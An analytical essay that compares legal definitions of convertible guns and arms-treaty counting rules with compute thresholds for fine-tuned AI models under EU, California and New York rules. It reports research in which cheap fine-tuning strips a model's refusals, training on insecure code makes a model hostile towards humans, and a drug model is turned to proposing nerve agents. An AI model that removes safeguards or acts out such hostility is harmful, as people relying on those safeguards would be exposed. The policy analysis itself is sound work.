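The Contender case concerned a gun that nobody had yet converted, whereas the question with bump stocks was whether a rifle already fitted with one had become a machine gun. The 1934 Act defines a machine gun as a weapon that shoots, is designed to shoot or "can be readily restored to shoot" more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". The definition also covers parts designed and intended for converting a weapon into a machine gun. A semi-automatic rifle falls outside it because, although it reloads itself, it fires only one shot per trigger pull.

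A bump stock replaces the part of a semi-automatic rifle that rests against the shoulder with a plastic casing in which the rest of the gun can slide. The shooter keeps one finger still on a ledge and pushes the front of the rifle forward with the other hand. When the gun fires, the recoil drives it backwards, so the trigger moves away from the finger and resets. The forward push then brings the trigger against the finger again. This repeats while the shooter keeps up the right pressure and has ammunition.

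In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles with bump stocks to fire hundreds of rounds into a concert crowd within minutes. He killed 58 people and wounded more than 500. The ATF had concluded more than ten times that such rifles were not machine guns, but in 2018 it changed its interpretation and ordered owners to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in. Michael Cargill handed in two under protest and sued.

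In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), six Supreme Court justices held that a semiautomatic rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun. Justice Thomas read "function of the trigger" as the movement that sets off the firing mechanism. With a bump stock, the trigger still has to reset and move again for every shot, so the rifle fires one shot per function, only faster. He added that the rifle does not fire "automatically", because the shooter must keep pushing it forward.

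Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, looked at what the shooter does and how fast the gun fires. An ordinary person can fire an AR-15, a common semi-automatic rifle, about 60 times a minute, and a professional sport shooter up to 180 times. With a bump stock, it fires 400 to 800 times a minute. The M16, a military rifle that everyone agrees is a machine gun, fires 700 to 950. She read "a single function of the trigger" as a single act that starts the firing, whether the mechanism that sustains it is inside or outside the gun. In an earlier case, a federal appeals court had treated a rifle as a machine gun because its owner attached a motorised fishing reel that worked the trigger for him. Cargill did not challenge that kind of classification.

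Justice Alito voted with the majority but accepted most of Sotomayor's point about harm. He wrote that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between the two weapons, and that the Las Vegas shooting had shown they could have the same lethal effect. But he thought the Court had to follow the text, which Congress could amend.

The majority's reading of the mechanism is plausible, and it shows the drawback of defining a weapon by how it works. An inventor can study the definition and get the same result with a different mechanism. One bump-stock manufacturer advertised its product as the closest thing to fully automatic fire that was still legal. Thomas noted that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire, which would be a capability test.

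A definition based only on the rate of fire someone could achieve might cover ordinary semi-automatic rifles, because a person can bump-fire an unmodified rifle by hooking the trigger finger through a belt loop. Sotomayor answered that shooting from the belt loop takes strength and skill and is inaccurate, while a bump stock does the difficult part for the shooter. A workable rate-of-fire limit would therefore have to specify the shooter's skill and equipment.

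### Twenty-one minutes with a gun kit

The next year the Court considered guns sold as kits of parts. The Gun Control Act covers any weapon, "including a starter gun", that will fire a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It also treats the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm. Some companies sold kits with an unfinished frame and argued that these were not yet firearms, so they needed no licence, serial number or background check. Police call the guns built from these kits ghost guns. Law-enforcement agencies submitted about 1,600 ghost guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, and almost none could be traced.

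In 2022 the ATF issued a rule covering kits that a buyer can readily complete. The proposed version, as printed in the trade magazine *Small Arms Review*, defined "readily" as describing a process that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though not necessarily the quickest or easiest available. Officials were to weigh factors including time, difficulty, expertise, equipment, extra parts and expense, none of them decisive. Gun makers and hobbyists sued before the ATF could enforce the rule, arguing that the Gun Control Act could never cover a kit.

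The Supreme Court's main example in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) was a kit that Polymer80 sold as "Buy Build Shoot". It contained all the parts of a Glock-style semi-automatic pistol. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit built the gun in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from public YouTube videos. To finish the frame, a novice had to remove some plastic tabs and drill a few holes, which took minutes.

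This was one trial by an agency with a stake in the result, but sellers' advertising supports its finding. The government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that sellers had called their products "ridiculously easy to assemble and dummy-proof" and promised a working gun within 15 minutes of opening the mail.

Justice Gorsuch, writing for seven justices, applied the statute in two steps. The kit first had to be a "weapon". He observed that people use the names of man-made things for unfinished examples when their function is obvious, as when a friend calls a flat-packed IKEA purchase a table. A soldier's rifle is still a weapon when it is taken apart for cleaning. The Act itself treats an unaltered starter gun as a weapon, although it has a blocked barrel and is made to fire blanks at sporting events.

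The second step was to decide whether the kit could readily be converted into a working gun, and Gorsuch again used the starter gun for comparison. Starter guns normally cannot fire bullets and are not designed to, so he reasoned that Congress must have included them because it thought they could readily be converted. An earlier court had found that a person with no specialist knowledge could convert one in less than an hour with a power tool from a hardware shop. The Polymer80 kit took no more time, effort, expertise or special equipment, so it too counted as readily convertible.

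The Court did not make one hour of assembly the cutoff. Gorsuch compared the difficulty of drawing a line to the old puzzle of removing grains from a heap of sand, where at some point no heap remains but nobody can say which grain made the difference. He left for later cases any kits that lack essential parts or require uncommon tools and long work. He also left open how much weight the ATF may give to jigs, tools and instructions when it judges an unfinished frame. The rule already excluded raw castings and other pieces that nobody could clearly identify as an unfinished part of a weapon.

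Justice Thomas, dissenting, noted that a 1938 law had covered "any part or parts" of a gun and that Congress had dropped those words in 1968, keeping only the frame or receiver. The challengers also feared that, by the same reasoning, the receiver of an ordinary AR-15 might count as a machine-gun receiver because someone could convert it. Gorsuch answered that the 1934 Act, which covers machine guns, was a different statute with different language, and that the government did not claim the power to treat AR-15 receivers that way.

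Flexible terms like "readily", or "easily modified" in some definitions of AI models, let legislators avoid choosing a number, but the people who must comply may not know what the law covers. Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but warned that its line was "not entirely clear". He was partly reassured that prosecutors must prove a person knew the conduct was unlawful for most licensing and record-keeping violations, though background-check offences require less. Justice Sotomayor thought the worry unfounded because a manufacturer can send the ATF a product and ask for a classification.

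The Court refused to apply the rule of lenity this time. The Contender package took less time to convert than the Polymer80 kit, so speed cannot explain the different outcomes. The two statutes are worded differently, but the results also fit Souter's distinction, because the kit could become only a gun, while the Contender's parts had a lawful use that many buyers would want.

### Counting missiles by type

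ATF staff can open a gun kit and time its assembly, but in the 1970s American and Soviet officials had to check each other's missiles mainly by satellite, which let them count silos but not the warheads under a nose cone. This mattered because both countries were fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), separate warheads that one missile releases towards different targets. In November 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on a framework that allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

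The resulting treaty, SALT II, dealt with warheads the other side could not see by counting missiles and launchers by type. Each side could observe the other's flight tests with radar and by recording the missiles' radio signals. Under the treaty, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT II Text*, once a side had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as having them. Likewise, once a side had developed and tested a launcher for such a missile, all launchers of that type counted, except those for tests and training.

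If a country has 100 silos of one type and puts MIRVed missiles in 40 of them and single-warhead missiles in the rest, all 100 count towards its MIRV limit. This rule affected two Soviet bases, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where silos for older single-warhead missiles closely resembled silos for a MIRVed missile.

Type-counting is deliberately over-inclusive. It counts warheads a government has not deployed so that the government gains nothing by swapping missiles in secret. It also ties the count to flight tests, which the other side can see. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, carried the idea further by counting warheads. Under the State Department's *START Treaty*, each missile of a new type counted as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles its owner had ever flight-tested on that type. A missile of a type tested with ten and deployed with four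 would still count as carrying ten.

### Differences that a satellite can see

Bombers were harder because one airframe can do several jobs. SALT II listed the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev as heavy bombers. It also included future types that could do the same work, and types equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres (San Diego State University's *SALT II* (1979)). Bombers with such missiles counted towards the same 1,320 limit as MIRVed missiles, so each side needed to know which aircraft carried them.

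SALT II solved this by making an exception for aircraft with "functionally related observable differences". An aircraft of a heavy-bomber type did not count if visible features indicated that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The same rule applied to aircraft that would otherwise count as cruise-missile carriers. The Soviet Union agreed to give such differences to the 31 Myasishchev aircraft it used as flying tankers within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments said they would respect its limits, and the United States did so until 1986.

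A promise or a switch inside the cockpit is not an "observable" difference. A coat of paint is observable but not "functionally related", since a painted tanker could still drop bombs. The warning that Thompson/Center carved into its rifle stock would not have been functionally related either, because it did nothing to stop a customer from fitting the short barrel. Governments sometimes accepted a plain marker when an aircraft's owner was admitting to a capability instead of denying it, because a country gains little by falsely marking a bomber as one that counts toward a treaty limit. The US Air Force, for example, added curved fairings at the wing roots of the B-52Gs that it equipped with cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could identify them.

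Such features could be very small. The Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Opening Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXVI (Part 1)* (2004) concern the covers over the joints where pylons for cruise missiles could be attached to B-1 bombers. The covers helped distinguish the bomber under START I, so American and Russian officials had to agree on how to replace them.

### Taking a bomber out of the count

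New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and nuclear bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. It counted the warheads actually on each missile, rather than assuming a number for each missile type as before. Each side declared its warheads, and the other could check through up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Each deployed nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, and also counted toward the limit of 700.

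In the treaty's first year, 39 retired B-52Gs still counted as deployed bombers even though nobody flew them. The air force planned to remove them from the count by cutting the tail off each one, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. *First B-52H becomes New START compliant ground trainer* (McCasland, 2013) describes how the air force removed another bomber from the count by turning it into a training aid that stays on the ground.

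The third way kept the aircraft flying. The air force converted 30 operational B-52Hs, and 12 in storage, so that they could use only conventional weapons. *Air Force Converts First B-52 Bomber from Nuclear to Conventional-Only Capability* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) reported that the process preserved the aircraft's full conventional abilities. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who headed Global Strike Command, said converted bombers would have an externally visible "box" so that observers could identify them (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-52 Denuclearization Set to Begin*). The conversions left 46 B-52Hs and 20 B-2s able to carry nuclear weapons. Russian inspectors could visit converted bombers to confirm that they remained conventional.

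Despite these measures, Russia complained from 2018 that it could not confirm that the converted B-52Hs and some converted submarine launch tubes were incapable of using nuclear weapons. The United States maintained that it had met the treaty's requirements. A cheap, reversible conversion suits the owner, but it leaves the other side depending on repeated inspections, which cutting off a bomber's tail makes unnecessary.

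Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. This ended the legal limits on both sides' forces and the duty not to hide them from each other's satellites. A law that President Biden signed in December 2024 had already authorised the air force to reverse the conversions if the treaty expired. According to the Nautilus Institute's *After New START*, the 30 operational aircraft could regain their nuclear role fairly quickly. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reported that the air force was ready to make the whole fleet of 76 nuclear-capable if directed.

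### How easy, and how visible

The gun cases and the treaties set the point of regulation at different stages of conversion:

| Thing before conversion | What it could become | Work needed | Legal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starter gun | Working gun | Under an hour with a shop-bought power tool | A firearm already |
| Polymer80 kit | Working pistol | 21 minutes with common tools | A firearm already |
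| Contender pistol with rifle kit | Short-barrelled rifle | A few minutes at most | Unregulated as a short-barrelled rifle until someone assembles one |
| Single-warhead missile in a silo type tested for MIRVs | MIRVed missile in the same silo | Replacing the missile | Silo counted as MIRVed under SALT II |
| Conventional-only B-52H | Nuclear bomber | Work by air force technicians | Outside the New START count |

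Ease of conversion does not explain every case in the table, because the law left the quickest conversion alone until assembly. Whether outsiders can observe a conversion explains some of the others. Nobody watches a buyer finish a pistol at home, so a rule that applied only after the last hole was drilled would take effect when the seller, the only person with records to keep, was no longer involved. The treaty parties could leave a converted bomber out of the count because inspectors expected to notice if its owner changed it back. When inspectors could not look inside a silo, the parties counted it as if it were in its most dangerous configuration.

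If conversion is easy and hidden, the law has to regulate the unconverted thing, which will also burden innocent owners. If officials can observe conversion in time to respond, they can leave the unconverted thing alone, even when converting it is fairly easy. This works only while they can keep observing. A B-52H that New START did not count as a nuclear bomber in 2019 had the same wiring and external box in 2026, but was under much less outside scrutiny.

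## Fine-tuning and the making of a new regulated model

American firearms law covers gun kits because buyers can finish them quickly and privately. Anyone who has an AI model's weights can similarly change the model quickly and privately by fine-tuning it on rented computers, and the new file looks like the old one. Lawmakers have had to decide whether the result is still the original model or a new one, and whether the original developer or the person who changed it should be responsible for it.

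### What fine-tuning changes and costs

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The number and arrangement of the weights normally stay the same, but their values change, which can alter the model's knowledge, its style and which requests it refuses.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe several forms of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on material from one field, such as contracts. Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback rewards the answers that a rater prefers. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of corrections that can be shared as a separate file.

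The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimate the number of operations needed to train a large language model as roughly six times the number of weights, multiplied by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Training a model with 500 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning that model on 1.7 billion tokens, about as much text as 12,500 long books, takes about 5 × 10^21 operations, one six-thousandth of the original training.

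The table converts these figures into time and money. The times are for Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, as in one of the Commission's examples, and the costs are based on an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour. The two middle rows are the EU thresholds for modified models.

| Work on the example model | Operations | Tokens read | Chip-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 3 × 10^25 | 10 trillion | 17 million | $34 million |
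| EU line for a modifier | 10^25 | 3.3 trillion | 5.6 million | $11 million |
| EU line if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 trillion | 1.9 million | $3.7 million |
| The company's fine-tuning | 5 × 10^21 | 1.7 billion | 2,800 | $5,600 |

### "Easily modified" and other abandoned rules

President Biden's October 2023 executive order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of weights, that performed at a high level on seriously dangerous tasks or "could be easily modified" to do so. One such task was helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

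The word "easily" in the order resembles "readily" in gun law, but the order did not specify how much time, money or skill it allowed. Officials did not have to settle this for the main reporting duty, because the order set interim thresholds of 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Nobody had tested the word in court by the time President Trump revoked the order.

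California's SB 1047, as the legislature passed it in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause catastrophic harm.

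According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill defined "post-training modification" broadly, to include fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. Meta and other supporters of open weights objected that a developer cannot control what strangers do with a file they have downloaded. That is true, but before releasing the file, a developer can test what a stranger could do with it.

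Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

The third abandoned rule would have controlled exports of model weights. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added weights to its control list for the first time, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world. The rule exempted open weights, which developers publish for anyone to download, and the weights of any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The threshold for control would therefore have risen as open models improved. This avoided the main flaw of the old supercomputer threshold, which stayed in force after ordinary computers exceeded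 it.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. Even if enforced, the control would have done little to limit fine-tuning, because it did not cover published weights, which are the easiest for outsiders to modify.

### The European one-third line

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under the Act, fine-tuning may turn a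 model into a new one, but the Act sets no test for when it does.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, published in July 2025, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission borrowed this idea from EU product law, under which an important overhaul can turn an old product into a new one. Its "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

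The Commission made the threshold relative to the original training compute so that it would apply equally to large and small models. By the rule of thumb, both original and further training take 6 × weights × tokens operations, so the weights cancel and the ratio of further to original training is new tokens over original tokens. Someone who retrains a language model in full therefore reaches the threshold with roughly a third as much text as it was originally trained on. The example company would need 3.3 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, and its fine-tuning, at 5 × 10^21, is one two-thousandth of that.

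A modifier may not know how much compute the original model took to train, because developers often keep this secret. If the modifier cannot reasonably find or estimate the figure, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of a legal threshold. That threshold is 10^25 operations for an original model with systemic risk, which gives a limit of 3.3 × 10^24, and 10^23 for any other general-purpose model, which gives 3.3 × 10^22. A developer's secrecy can make the limit much stricter for others. If a model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, a modifier who knows this may use up to 1.7 × 10^24, but one who does not may use only 3.3 × 10^22, a fiftieth as much. The example company is below the strictest of these limits by a factor of nearly seven.

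An annex explains what computation to count. For models with systemic risk, the count includes computation used to make private synthetic training data, even data the developer later threw away. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose answers a smaller model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation. Estimates may be off by 30 per cent, so someone who modifies the example model and estimates 9 × 10^24 operations could have used anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, which could be above or below the threshold.

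Under the annex, a merged model's total also includes the computation used to train the models it was made from. Averaging the weights of two models takes almost no computation, but if each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25. It then appears to fall under the presumption of systemic risk, although neither original model did.

A modifier who crosses the one-third threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties for the new model. The guidelines justify this on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risk. The weakest point in this reasoning is the implication that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes.

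The line applies only to those other than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that further training by the original provider is part of the same model's life and never creates a new model. The same work can therefore have different legal results depending on who does it. When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's own servers, the guidelines suggest looking at who controls the weights.

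An April 2025 draft also covered modifiers whose work first took a model's total past 10^25 operations. Hacker and Holweg welcomed this rule because it would have stopped people from splitting one large training project among several companies. The final passages on modifiers omit it. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company does not become a provider under the criterion because it added less than a quarter of the original amount. The Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk, though it would then have to decide which company should carry the duties.

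According to the guidelines, few modifications met the criterion in 2025, and it was "primarily forward-looking". In March 2026 the coding company Cursor released Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. A Cursor employee said that about a quarter of the total compute came from the original model. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times the compute used to train the original, or about nine times the European threshold.

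The guidelines do not bind companies or the EU's Court of Justice, the only body that can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers. Because the guidelines call the one-third threshold "indicative", the Commission might be able to pursue a modifier who changed a model drastically with little computation. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass that threshold.

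### California and New York count the total

California enacted SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". So a company that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has a frontier model.

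The rule is harder to apply when one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it. The law places its duties on a "frontier developer", a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. If a small firm spends 5 × 10^21 operations fine-tuning an open model that took 1.2 × 10^26 to train, the result is a frontier model by its total, but the firm used almost none of that computation. On a narrow reading, the firm is not a frontier developer. The legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier supports this reading.

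However, the narrow reading leaves a gap. If an outsider adds 5 × 10^25 operations to an open model that took 8 × 10^25, the total is 1.3 × 10^26, but neither company used 10^26 by itself. The clause that counts the original run makes more sense here if the outsider inherits the earlier total, but on that broad reading the small firm would inherit it too. The European rule distinguishes the outsider from the small firm more clearly, because the outsider has added 63 per cent of the original compute and the small firm far less than one per cent.

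A frontier developer must publish a report before it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a public safety framework how they decide which modifications qualify. This suits a company that knows its models well, but it also lets the company set the standard for when it must report.

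New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's threshold and counting rule almost word for word, so the same uncertainty about outsiders applies. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

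New York's lawmakers first passed a broader definition. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes that version as having two categories of frontier model, the second covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. The amended Act omits the second category, so a developer can transfer much of a frontier model's ability into a smaller model without passing the threshold of 10^26 operations.

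The example model, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, is outside both state laws. Fine-tuning raises its total to only 3.0005 × 10^25, less than a third of their threshold.

| Rule | When a modified model counts | Who answers for it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | The original "could be easily modified" into a dangerous model | Original developer | Revoked January 2025 |
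| SB 1047, California | Fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million | Modifier above the line, original developer below it | Vetoed September 2024 |
| EU guidelines | Modification used more than a third of the original compute | Modifier above the line | In use, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| SB 53, California | Original and later training together exceed 10^26 | Frontier developer | In force |
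| RAISE Act, New York | Same as California | Frontier developer | In force from 1 January 2027 |

By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, considering whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models. But a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

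### Does computation track danger?

All the rules now in use are based on the assumption that more computation means more change, and more change means more risk. The 2022 drug-discovery experiment that the OPCW's working group cited was already evidence against this. Scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American firm, had a model that normally penalised molecules it predicted would be toxic. For a conference on chemical weapons, they changed it to reward those molecules instead. In less than six hours, on the firm's own server, it proposed 40,000 molecules that scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and some previously unknown compounds.

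The researchers made none of these molecules, so the result concerns only predicted toxicity. Still, the model was far too small to be covered by any compute threshold, and it became dangerous through a change of goal that took almost no effort. A purpose test like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention would have fitted the case much better.

General language models can also change a great deal with little training. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, made it comply with requests it had previously refused. They also found that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened its safeguards somewhat. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that standard tests often miss such accidental damage, and that a developer cannot recall open weights after releasing them.

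A small amount of training can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. Their January 2026 paper in *Nature* reported rates of up to half in some models. A company that fine-tuned a model this way would use thousands of times less compute than the European threshold. The original provider could hardly have foreseen the result, although the guidelines assume that unforeseeable changes come from large modifications.

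These experiments changed how the models behaved more than what they were able to do. In August 2025, before releasing two open-weight models called gpt-oss, OpenAI studied whether fine-tuning could add dangerous capabilities. Its researchers assumed that a skilled attacker would fine-tune the weights, so they trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open models.

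The study supports using the original model's compute as a rough guide. Even determined fine-tuning did not lift gpt-oss past a stronger closed model, which suggests that the starting point limited how capable the researchers could make it. But a company with an interest in releasing the model ran the tests, and the result applies to one model in 2025, while a stronger open model would start from a higher level.

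The one-third threshold also lets an attacker do a lot of fine-tuning without becoming a provider. OpenAI said that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million H100-hours, so a modifier could use almost 700,000, worth about $1.4 million at $2 an hour, and stay below the threshold.

Developers can make fine-tuning harder by removing dangerous material from the original training data. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute tried this in 2025 with a model of about 7 billion weights. The filtered model resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the model's original training data, so an attacker could train on much more text than the test used and still stay far below a third of the original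 amount.

Filtering has held up less well in biology models. Evo 2 is an open model trained on DNA, and its developers deliberately left out viruses that infect humans and related organisms. In November 2025 James Black and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned a version of it on such viruses. The model became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen. It also had some success, though well short of reliable, at identifying mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape immunity. The team tested only prediction and did not make any virus.

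None of the current rules fits such a model well. The larger version of Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train, about 20 times the limit for biological models in Biden's revoked order but far below California's and New York's thresholds. It also exceeds the 10^23 operations in the European criterion for a general-purpose model, but does not meet the criterion because it cannot generate language, images or video. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. A rule based on training data and subject would identify dangerous tools of this kind better than one based on compute.

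### Adding consequences to the count

Hacker and Holweg accept that a compute threshold is useful but think it misses too much. They argue that treating small fine-tuning jobs as insignificant by default is technically wrong, since a small dataset can change a model's behaviour sharply. For example, an organisation might use hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. If the organisation does not count as a provider, it has no duty to assess the new risk. Nobody else has that duty either, because the original developer did not do the fine-tuning and may not know about it.

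They propose a "compute and consequence scanning" test. A modifier who uses more than one third of the original compute normally becomes a provider. Below that threshold, a modifier must still carry out a structured check of what could go wrong, adapted from a method engineers use to find likely product failures, and becomes a provider if the check reveals major risks. They also considered requiring every modifier to prove by testing that the risk had not materially changed, which would fit the AI Act's focus on risk, but decided against it because many small firms could not afford the testing.

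Under this test, the rules usually would not cover a factory that fine-tunes a model on its own well-kept machine records. They would cover a firm that used data full of hate speech or strong bias, however little computation it used. The heaviest safety duties would apply only if the new risk were systemic.

The test would catch some cases that the one-third line misses, but "major risks" is as vague as "easily modified", so two careful firms could check similar models and reach different answers. The insecure-code experiment shows another problem. Someone reviewing the flawed training code would expect the model to write flawed code, but would probably not predict hostility towards humans, which only testing the finished model would reveal. The check also relies on modifiers to complete it honestly, which someone who wants a dangerous model will not do.

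A compute threshold is more predictable, because a company knows in advance how much compute it will use and a regulator can check the amount from the records of the chips used. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said the compute criterion for general-purpose models should be fairly easy for companies to assess. The threshold for modifiers is harder to apply, because it depends on a figure that the original developer may keep secret, but most firms are so far below the threshold that this will not matter.

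This advantage is important because there are so many modified models. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, in July 2025, and many of these are variations on a few originals. If a firm that spends $5,600 on fine-tuning had to pay for a serious safety evaluation, the evaluation could easily cost more than the model. Many firms would then stop modifying models or ignore the rule.

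Mistakes about most modifiers also do fairly little harm, because the European duties mostly require documentation. A fine-tuner who escapes them is still subject to criminal law, including laws against helping someone make a chemical weapon. The line therefore works well enough for deciding who has to keep records. It is much less suited to deciding which models are dangerous, since someone can remove a model's refusals for less than a dollar.

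Much of the danger in small modifications is easier to assess before release. Hacker and Holweg similarly argue that one developer at the source can usually reduce a risk at lower cost than a thousand firms downstream. OpenAI's study shows that a developer can fine-tune its own model as an attacker would and publish the results. The AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing. If that testing included hostile fine-tuning that uses little compute, the one-third threshold would matter less, because someone would have examined the most dangerous small changes before others could make them. Providers of open models below 10^25 operations would still have no such duty unless the Commission designated the model as having systemic risk. By the Commission's method of counting, gpt-oss is one of these models, at roughly 4 × 10^24 operations.

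## Tools and scaffolding around a model

People can also extend a model's abilities without training it, for example by connecting it to a code runner or wrapping it in a program that keeps it working for hours. This uses no training compute, so it can never reach the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers, however much it changes what the model can do.

### How a text predictor comes to act

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. It can write a command that deletes a file, but the file stays where it is until another program runs the command. Scaffolding, which engineers often call a harness, is that other program. When someone asks a model to fix a software bug, the process usually goes like this:

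1. The scaffolding assembles a text containing the request, some instructions and a list of tools, with the format for calling each one.
2. The model continues the text. To see the faulty file, it writes a line in that format naming the tool and the file.
3. The scaffolding recognises the line as a tool call, opens the file and adds its contents to the text.
4. The model continues the longer text, perhaps with a corrected version of the file and a command to run the project's tests.
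5. The scaffolding saves the correction, runs the tests and adds any error messages to the text.
6. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or the scaffolding reaches its limit on steps.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle mathematically. At step t the job has a state s, which includes everything that has happened so far. The scaffolding selects part of it, c(s), to show the model. The model's weights, which are the same at every step, determine how likely it is to take each possible action a, given c(s). The action produces a result o, such as an error message, and the scaffolding combines s, a and o into the state for step t + 1.

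In this description, the model has no record of earlier steps except what the scaffolding includes in its input. The scaffolding also controls what to drop when the text grows too long, whether to retry after an error, and when to stop. A long job can fail because the scaffolding dropped the original instructions, even if the model handles each step well. The weights still matter because developers now train models to call tools, and a model without that training uses them poorly.

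### The same model with different scaffolding

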